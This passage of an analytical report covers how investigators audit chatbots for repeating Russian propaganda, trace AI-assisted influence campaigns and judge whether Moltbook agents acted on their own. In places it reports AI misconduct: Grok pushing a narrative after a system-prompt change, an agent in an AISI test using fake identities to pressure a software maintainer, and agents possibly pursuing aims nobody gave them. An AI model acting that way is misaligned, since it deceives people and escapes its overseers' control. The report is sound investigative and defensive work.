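Neither audit compared answers with search on and off, so neither can show that Pravda's articles changed any model's weights. The articles could still reach the training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers blocked known propaganda domains. They still found so much problematic Russian material that they removed whole topics, about 5% of the Russian documents. This shows that such text is common in web collections and that developers can filter much of it out.

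Volný cites Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents, but that figure is for training a model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, not to repeat a false claim about the news. A convincing test would use claims that only the Pravda network had published and, with search off, compare versions of a model trained before and after those claims appeared. Until someone runs such a test, retrieval is the better-supported explanation for the Pravda links, and any effect on the model's weights is a guess.

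### Audits from 2026

Later audits have produced rates from 17% to 71%, largely because they chose different questions and counted different things.

The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, gives its main result as 16.6% of 3,000 answers. These answers supported or amplified the organisation's claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31% used its narratives without naming their source, and 52% directly refuted them.

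For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that studies online disinformation, chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. One was Russia's supposed capture of the town of Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%.

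| Audit | Subjects | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims that Pravda spread, with some hostile prompts | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Broad and narrow claims, yes-or-no questions | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | 17% |
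| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim in any way | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| GDI, the same answers | The same | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

Other counts measure which media chatbots cite. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a finding by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses". That figure concerns citations in answers about global conflicts, and an answer can cite state media to contradict them. NDR found Pravda among the sources for only two of 30 queries.

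The most encouraging result comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports an August 2026 test with 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NewsGuard's researchers helped write the questions, and the chatbots "did surprisingly well", according to the article's title. The falsehoods first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so a model whose training data ended earlier would have had to rely on search.

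GDI also tried one of the tests in the decision table. It blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's search and compared 34 matched answers. The block reduced the number of searches that returned at least one of those sites from 30 of 34 to one. Yet the answers agreed with the contested claim about equally often, in 10 cases under one condition and 13 under the other. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result suggests the blocked sites weren't the only source of the claims.

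Research on search engines supports this. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives and judged that 18% supported the narrative. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream outlets had published many of them. Providing good evidence may work better than removing bad sites. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims.

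None of these audits measures how often ordinary users run into such claims, but web traffic gives a partial answer. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin sites in the last three months of 2025. ChatGPT sent over 88,000 of them to RT, a Russian state broadcaster that gets hundreds of millions of views from other sources. Many people read an answer without clicking a link, so the visits undercount exposure. They also don't show whether the answers endorsed the sites' claims.

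### When the language changes the answer

A chatbot that rejects a claim in English may accept it in Russian, and one possible reason is that it finds different pages. In the search results that Tonneau and colleagues collected, 36% of the Russian pages supported the narrative, compared with 20% of the English ones and 8% of the Hindi ones. When search is switched on, differences between a chatbot's answers in two languages may therefore reflect the pages it found as well as how the model behaves in each language.

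Kamińska and Klynina avoided this by running their four models directly, without a product's search or system prompt. They asked each model to divide 100% between a position that matches the historical record and the Russian narrative that contradicts it. Across ten detailed questions in Russian, the average share for the factual position was:

| Model | Adapted for | Factual position |
|---|---|---|
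| Saiga | Russian users | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian users | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | No particular country | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian users | 50.5% |

Two models adapted for Ukrainian users gave very different results, so a model's intended audience is a poor predictor of its answers. Language seemed to amplify an existing difference. Lapa scored below the four-model average by 9.5 points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian, while Saiga scored above it by 5.5, 7 and 9 points, respectively.

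Lapa gave the factual position 30% on whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", and Saiga gave it 95%. Both listed much the same facts, but Saiga labelled the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa treated them as a legitimate school of history. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's Russian training text contained more rebuttals of these narratives, but they didn't examine the training text, so the cause remains uncertain.

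The format of the question mattered nearly as much as the language. When Gemma was asked in Russian for a detailed analysis of whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, it concluded that the evidence for this was "significantly stronger" but then gave that view only 35%. When asked for a quick summary, it gave 75%. A percentage that a model is forced to give can contradict the text it comes with, so these scores are only a rough measure of what a user would read. The researchers also removed the randomness from the models' choices, so all five repetitions of each question gave the same score. This makes the results easy to reproduce but doesn't show how a small change in wording would affect them.

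Commercial products may differ more. Volný reports that Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian-language answers, but doesn't name the study.

### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball. Many of its answers to unconnected users converged on this one narrative.

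The pattern of answers alone narrowed down the cause. The questions couldn't have prompted the answers, since they weren't about South Africa. Search results were an unlikely cause, because a search for a baseball player's salary would be unlikely to return pages about South African farmers. Training could have caused the behaviour, but a slant from training would more likely show up when users asked about South Africa. A changed system prompt fits the pattern much better, especially since the behaviour began and ended within about a day.

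xAI confirmed this the next day. Its statement said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's usual review and violated its policies. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the review of changes and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

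Outsiders could verify the replies and their times, because Grok had posted them in public, and could read the prompts that xAI then published. They couldn't check who had made the change, whether anyone had approved it, or its exact wording, because xAI's statement didn't include any names or the altered text. In some replies, Grok said that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. These replies fit xAI's account but add little evidence for it, because a model can generate a plausible but false explanation of its own behaviour.

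The evidence is therefore strong that a changed system prompt caused the episode, but the only evidence that the change was unauthorised is xAI's own statement. Outsiders could have quickly tested the cause at the time by asking the same model the same questions through the API. If it had answered normally, the fault would have had to be in the product on X.

### Monitoring a chatbot over time

Most audits take place on one day, so they can't show whether a chatbot is getting worse or what happened just before it changed. To find out, an investigator has to begin repeated audits before anything goes wrong.

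The town's analyst could write 30 neutral questions about the campaign's claims and add ten on unrelated subjects such as recipes and football, to catch an episode like Grok's. She should keep the wording fixed and ask each question several times, each time in a new conversation. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, and the answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, two sessions with Gemini disagreed on 17% of the questions on average, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots.

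However, repeating the same questions can't replace asking more of them. If 5% of answers contain a false claim, 300 independent answers would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. But if a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, ten answers to each of 30 questions contain no more information than one answer to each, and the standard error is about 4 points. The analyst should therefore compare answers to the same question under different conditions, as in the paired test for triggers.

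For every answer, she should save the full text, the date and time, the language, the search setting and the exact model version. Results can differ between versions of the same brand. In a small side test, Alyukov and colleagues found that Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of its answers and Grok-2 in none. She should also save the links and a copy of each linked page, since pages can change or vanish. She needs the full text as well as the links because GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing any sources, so GDI's researchers had to work out the sources from the text.

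It is better to record whether each answer asserts, attributes, warns about or refutes the claim than to give a single verdict. Anyone who prefers NewsGuard's rules or those of Alyukov and colleagues can then rescore the same answers. The scorers shouldn't know the date of an answer.

Such a record shows when a change happened, which helps to identify its cause. If several companies' chatbots start to repeat a claim in the same week and cite the same new pages, the pages are the likely reason. If one chatbot changes on the day of a new release and still gives the claim with search off, its training is the first cause to consider. If a product changes overnight while the API version stays the same, someone has probably edited the system prompt. At least a few of the questions should be asked daily, because a weekly check would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of catching Grok's day-long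 incident.

Fixed questions also become less informative over time, because fact-checkers publish rebuttals and companies correct the answers that made the news. A chatbot may therefore repeat last year's claims less often without handling this year's any better. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time, either by repeating them or by not answering, compared with 52% on the same measure in March. Nobody can tell how much of that drop was improvement without knowing whether the questions were equally hard both times. The analyst could add a few new claims each month and chart them separately from the old ones.

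## Deciding who or what was behind the influence

Suppose the town's analyst now knows that the 80 new accounts write unusually alike, that some of them post the same obscure links within minutes of one another, and that a model wrote many of their posts. The council wants to know who is responsible. Very different explanations would fit what she has found so far:

- People wrote the posts with a chatbot's help and published them.
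- People gave automated agents an aim, and the agents wrote and posted on their own.
- An AI system pursued an aim that nobody gave it.
- There was no campaign, only residents who read the same newsletter and use the same chatbot.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Finding a watermark does little to distinguish between these explanations, because residents use chatbots too. A leaked instruction, such as the checklist on one of Storm-1516's French sites, is more useful because it shows that somebody set the aim. The table lists other evidence that would make one explanation more or less likely.

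| Explanation | Raises its odds | Lowers its odds |
|---|---|---|
| People writing with AI help | Separate requests, typed in working hours; small manual changes before publication | Thousands of tailored replies, day and night, with no matching requests |
| People directing agents | A standing instruction that sets the aim; automated logins; one customer paying for many agents | Records of a person requesting and posting each text |
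| An AI system with its own aim | Complete records that contain no such instruction; the same behaviour when researchers rerun the agent | Payments, staff or reports to a superior; missing records |
| No campaign | Real people with long, unrelated histories; a public source for the shared wording | Invented identities; one person behind many accounts |

An aim that nobody gave the agent is the hardest of these to establish, because the investigator has to show that no one instructed the agent to pursue it, and outsiders normally can't see an agent's instructions. Separating the aim from the means also helps. If a shopkeeper tells an agent to win support for scrapping the car charge, and the agent decides to invent 80 residents, the shopkeeper chose the aim but the agent chose the deception.

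This explanation should also start with low odds. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. The odds aren't zero, because agents can do things their makers did not expect. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* mentions that OpenAI's own agents had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of two US government bodies, though that was not an influence operation.

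### What a provider's records add

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with a Telegram channel of the same name. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no declared connection to Rybar.

Six matches from one batch are nearly conclusive evidence of where the text came from. An investigator still has to check that the model produced the text before it was published, since anyone can paste a published post into a chatbot. Providers can check this because they know when their model produced each text. In another case from the same report, a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October, and it appeared the next day under what looked like a Spanish speaker's name.

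The matches don't show who ran the six X accounts. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets reached the accounts, which apparently also posted material its models had not written. Rybar's staff might have controlled them, or the accounts' owners might have taken ready-made posts from a shared supply. But the records support the first explanation in the table, because they show a person asking for the batch.

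An AI company's records can also reveal a campaign whose posts were not written by its models. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report named a rare hashtag, which OpenAI then found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so comparing them with the models' outputs would not have found the campaign.

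The investigation of the International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute in Israel, combined records with public clues. OpenAI could see that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any signs of this. An article on the Institute's website, which OpenAI's models had not written, called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the article was probably machine-translated from one of them. This is good evidence about the article's original language, but it doesn't identify the country or connect the article's writer to the ChatGPT users.

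Outsiders could check part of the case without OpenAI's records. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the Institute listed real experts without their consent, including some from the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank that published her article. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), the Institute "strongly rejects" a *Le Monde* report that drew on OpenAI's findings and linked the Institute to foreign operations. That denial is weak evidence, because an innocent institute and a front would both issue one.

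In October 2026, OpenAI exposed two more operations, which it named Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark was the Russian campaign in Latin America that used unwitting local staff. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that its operators hid behind an invented manager called Mia Clark and that its front, the Social Research Center, published more than 60 articles.

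OpenAI had to work out whether the Russian users controlled this centre or only watched it. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, the Bulgarian newspaper's summary of NBC News reporting, says that the users' internal reports discussed salaries and decisions about hiring and firing. Observers would have little reason to write about these, so OpenAI concluded that the users probably controlled the centre. The evidence for who employed the users is much weaker, and OpenAI named no Russian state body. The users asked ChatGPT about Politology, a supposed successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Employees might do that, but so might competitors or people looking for work there.

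Bogus Bylines placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's information placed his account in Iran, and that his X account had connected through a "West Asia android app". This support from other companies is useful because outsiders otherwise have to take the provider's word for what its records contain, as with xAI's explanation of the Grok episode.

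### Why operators' reports are poor evidence of effect

Operators often ask chatbots to write up their work. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, this was apparently the main use of ChatGPT in Dark Clark. These write-ups can be good evidence of what a team did. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a performance review that set out how a Chinese operation worked. The review closely matched the behaviour OpenAI saw on social media.

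Operators' own reports are weak evidence of what their work achieved, because the people writing them want to keep their jobs, contracts or budgets. In the clearest example, Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for. According to CNA, the Iranian operators used a misleading calculation to report their success on social media. Their comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts.

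An admission of failure deserves more trust, since the writer gains nothing from it. According to the Chinese user's reports, platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days of the start of the campaign against Takaichi. According to another report, fewer than 150 (0.3%) of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms received more than 300 shares or comments.

An investigator can check each claimed success against evidence that the operators did not produce. The Chinese user claimed that mass complaints had led X to restrict the account of a dissident called Hui Bo. OpenAI found that the account was restricted, but couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. The restriction makes the claim more believable, but doesn't prove that complaints were the cause.

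### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates operations on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* defines the first two and the last. The descriptions of the others below follow the reasons given for the ratings in 2026:

| Category | How far the operation spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community or one platform | – |
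| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | Bogus Bylines' comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute (low end); Rybar (top end) |
| 4 | Into mainstream media | Bogus Bylines' articles |
| 5 | As far as public comment by politicians | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, such as violence | – |

Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI placed in Category 5. Its operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Ukrainians admire Bandera as a nationalist leader, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested that Poland bar entry to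 people who professed support for Bandera.

This evidence is far better than the operators' own account, because journalists and a politician reacted in public. But the scale measures how far a story spread and who responded. It can't show whether the politician changed their mind or already held that view. An operation with a small audience can also get a high rating. In February, OpenAI placed two operations at the low end of Category 4 because news sites in Argentina and Africa had published some of their articles, though their social media pages had little impact.

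It is also hard to tell from the ratings how much AI contributed. Of the six tweets from the Rybar batch, one posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers had over 150,000 views, while one posted by an account with 827 followers had 57. OpenAI reasonably concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the fact that a model wrote the text.

### The Moltbook Illusion

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents on it were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Many observers took this as evidence that the agents had aims nobody had given them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this behavior came from people.

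The source of posts on Moltbook was in doubt from the start. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. A flaw in the site also let people post as any agent.

Li's main signal was timing. The software behind the agents wakes each one at set intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post immediately disturbs this rhythm. Li measured the disturbance with the coefficient of variation:

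CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours average 4 hours and have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.16. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 17 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.6. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered 226,938 posts over two weeks, and 9,838 agents had posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3% of these agents as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

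Li then traced six themes that had attracted attention. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular agents, and the manifestos began with an unclear one. Li could not classify the timing of the first posters on the other two themes. Li concluded that people had driven most of the viral content, and stressed that no theme had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

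That last point is weaker than it sounds, because four classifiable agents picked at random would have a 0.847⁴ = 51% chance of including no autonomous ones. Li also relied on the decline of these themes after Moltbook went offline for a time and owners had to reconnect their agents. The share of posts with anti-human content fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. However, the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's instructions encouraged, also fell to about a quarter of its earlier share, a steeper fall than for consciousness or Crustafarianism. Fading novelty could explain much of these declines.

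The shutdown was also the main test of the timing method. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular agents. But elsewhere Li explains a high autonomous share in the days after the restart by saying that regular agents came back before the human operators did. If either order would count as confirmation, the test is weak evidence for the method. The paper also gives conflicting dates for the shutdown. An outage from 31 January to 3 February, at the times given, would have lasted 68 hours, not the reported 44. The 44-hour figure fits only if the outage began on 1 February, the date given in the introduction.

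An agent may post at irregular times without any human involvement. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its checks has a CoV of 0.71 and is classified as unclear, even without human interference. To be classified as autonomous, it must post at more than three quarters of its checks. If p varies as the agent's interests change, the CoV could exceed 1.

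Regular timing can be misleading too. Li's autonomous agents typically posted 11.3 times a day, but an agent that checks in every four hours can post only six times a day, so some of them may have been running on an ordinary script. Anyone can also write a political aim into an agent's settings and let it post on schedule, which would make a human campaign look autonomous. At best, the method detects a person stepping in between posts, and it can't identify who set the aim.

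Li acknowledges that it was not known for certain who or what controlled any of the agents, and that 82% of the authors had posted too rarely to classify. Promotional wording and details of the owners' Twitter accounts showed no significant association with timing. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different kinds of human influence, but the result is also consistent with timing measuring something other than human influence.

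The evidence of coordination is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li analysed, almost all of them on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A single operator likely ran them with a script, though Li found the accounts' comments more varied than usual and doesn't rule out several operators.

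Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) found a similar concentration in political content in a later study, *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*. They classified 1% of 673,127 posts as political propaganda, and 50 agents had written 49% of those posts. They warn that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate agents, so the number of operators is unclear from this finding.

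Moltbook gave little reason to believe that its agents had aims of their own, because people could interfere in so many ways. Li's percentages are too uncertain to measure how much people interfered.

Logs make it far easier to tell whether a person was behind an agent's actions. In an August 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who looks after a program's code. The logs showed whether a person had asked for the fake identities, because a full log contains the agent's instructions and each of its actions. On Moltbook, by contrast, Li had to infer human involvement from the gaps between posts.

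### From clues to odds

The town's analyst has no such logs, so she has to combine weaker clues. Suppose she suspects that an agency in Russia runs the 80 accounts. Foreign operators sometimes join domestic disputes, so she starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then finds a phrase that looks like a literal translation from Russian, and several posts with Cyrillic letters in place of Latin ones. The platform also tells her that the accounts use a server that was used in an earlier Russian operation.

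She estimates how probable each clue would be if the agency ran the accounts and if it did not:

| Clue | Agency runs them | It does not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated phrase | 40% | 5% | 8 | 8 to 9 (47%) |
| Cyrillic letters, given the phrase | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 10 to 9 (53%) |
| Shared server | 30% | 2% | 15 | 150 to 9 (94%) |

The second row needs the most care. Considered on their own, Cyrillic letters might appear in 30% of cases where such an agency was responsible and 5% of other cases, a ratio of 6. But a Russian-speaking resident who translates her posts and switches between keyboards would produce both the phrase and the letters, so the letters add little evidence once the analyst has found the phrase.

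If she treated the clues as independent, she would multiply the odds by 6 instead of 1.25. The odds after two clues would be 48 to 9, or 84%, instead of 53%. After all three they would be 720 to 9, or almost 99%. Her stated chance of being wrong would fall from about 1 in 18 to 1 in 81 on the same evidence.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If only 2% of similar cases involved a Russian agency, the same three clues would give odds of 150 to 49, a probability of 75%. None of the clues would help her decide whether people or agents wrote the posts, because the agency could have used either.

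### False flags, hired firms and money

A false flag is an action made to look like someone else's work. The hoax in Peru was one because the operators arranged the school events and then blamed Ukraine for spreading extremism. In Ecuador, the same group circulated a fake recording in which the Ukrainian consul seemed to insult Ecuadorians.

Clues in a text are easy to plant. Suppose the possibility of a frame-up raises the chance of finding the translated phrase in the analyst's other cases from 5% to 10%. The phrase's likelihood ratio halves to 4, and her final probability drops from 94% to 89%, or from 75% to 60% with the lower starting odds. She should give more weight to traces that are hard to fake or that the operators tried to conceal. For example, OpenAI's records show that the Burke Institute's promoters told ChatGPT to hide signs of Russian, which people trying to frame Russia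 would have little reason to do.

It is harder to identify the client behind an operation when the operators work for a hired firm. One operation in OpenAI's February report defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentinian authorities had arrested. Its users were in several countries, and those in Pakistan were connected to a for-hire actor. One set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day and asked for daily progress reports. An investigator who knew only that some users were in Pakistan might have looked for a Pakistani motive.

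Similar arrangements appear elsewhere. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian-origin operation that "appeared consistent with" the work of a marketing company. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced posts against American data centres to a Chinese technology company that has several contracts with regional governments. Those contracts make government involvement more plausible, but the company could also have run the campaign to win new business.

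A firm's motive may be purely commercial. One Rybar-linked user had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients and edit a proposal for an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals. A sales pitch is evidence of an offer, so counting it as an operation would be a mistake.

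### Was anyone persuaded?

An investigator can know who ran a campaign without knowing whether it worked. Views and comments measure attention, and they may come from the operators' own accounts. On Moltbook, Jose and colleagues found that propaganda posts drew slightly more comments on average than other posts (7.8 compared with 7.0). But 69% of the comments under political propaganda were neither political nor propaganda.

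To show that the posts persuaded anyone, the analyst would need to know what the same people would have thought without them. She could survey residents and compare those who saw the posts with those who didn't, but people who already dislike the charge are more likely to follow accounts that attack it. A fairer test would be to show the posts to a random half of a group of volunteers, then ask everyone in the group about the charge. That would measure the effect of reading the posts in a study, which may differ from the effect of scrolling past them.

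Detecting a small effect also requires a very large sample. If half the residents oppose the charge and the posts raise this to 51%, she would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 0.05 level. The town may not have that many adults. If a survey of 500 people found no difference, the posts could still have shifted opinion enough to decide a close vote.

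### Wording for each level of confidence

OpenAI grades its claims about the Burke Institute separately. The ChatGPT accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but the company was "not in a position to determine" how the people in Israel were connected to them. This is good practice, because the evidence for one claim may be much stronger than for another. Readers interpret such words differently, however, so a report should define them. One workable scale is:

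| Probability | Wording | When the analyst might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | "Almost certainly", or a plain statement if records show it directly | The provider's records contain the same texts, produced before publication |
| 80–95% | "Very likely" | Independent clues agree, and reasonable changes to the assumptions keep the result in this range |
| 60–80% | "Likely" | The evidence favours one explanation, but a serious rival remains |
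| 40–60% | "The evidence does not favour either explanation" | The clues are weak or point in different directions |
| Below 40% | "Unlikely", with the figure | Another explanation fits clearly better |
| No sound estimate | "We could not determine" | The necessary records are missing |

The same evidence can be consistent with several explanations, so a writer who describes it as "consistent with" one of them should name the main alternative in the same sentence.

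The analyst's probability for a Russian agency ranged from 60% to 94%, depending on her starting odds and the risk of a false flag. She should choose her wording for the lower end of that range. If OpenAI had also confirmed that its records matched 41 of the posts, her report to the council might read:

> ChatGPT produced the text of 41 posts before they appeared online, according to OpenAI. We think an agency in Russia likely runs the 80 accounts, with a probability between 60% and 94%. The main alternative is a local group that includes Russian speakers. We could not determine who paid for the work, or whether people or automated agents published the posts. We have not measured whether the posts changed anyone's opinion of the charge.
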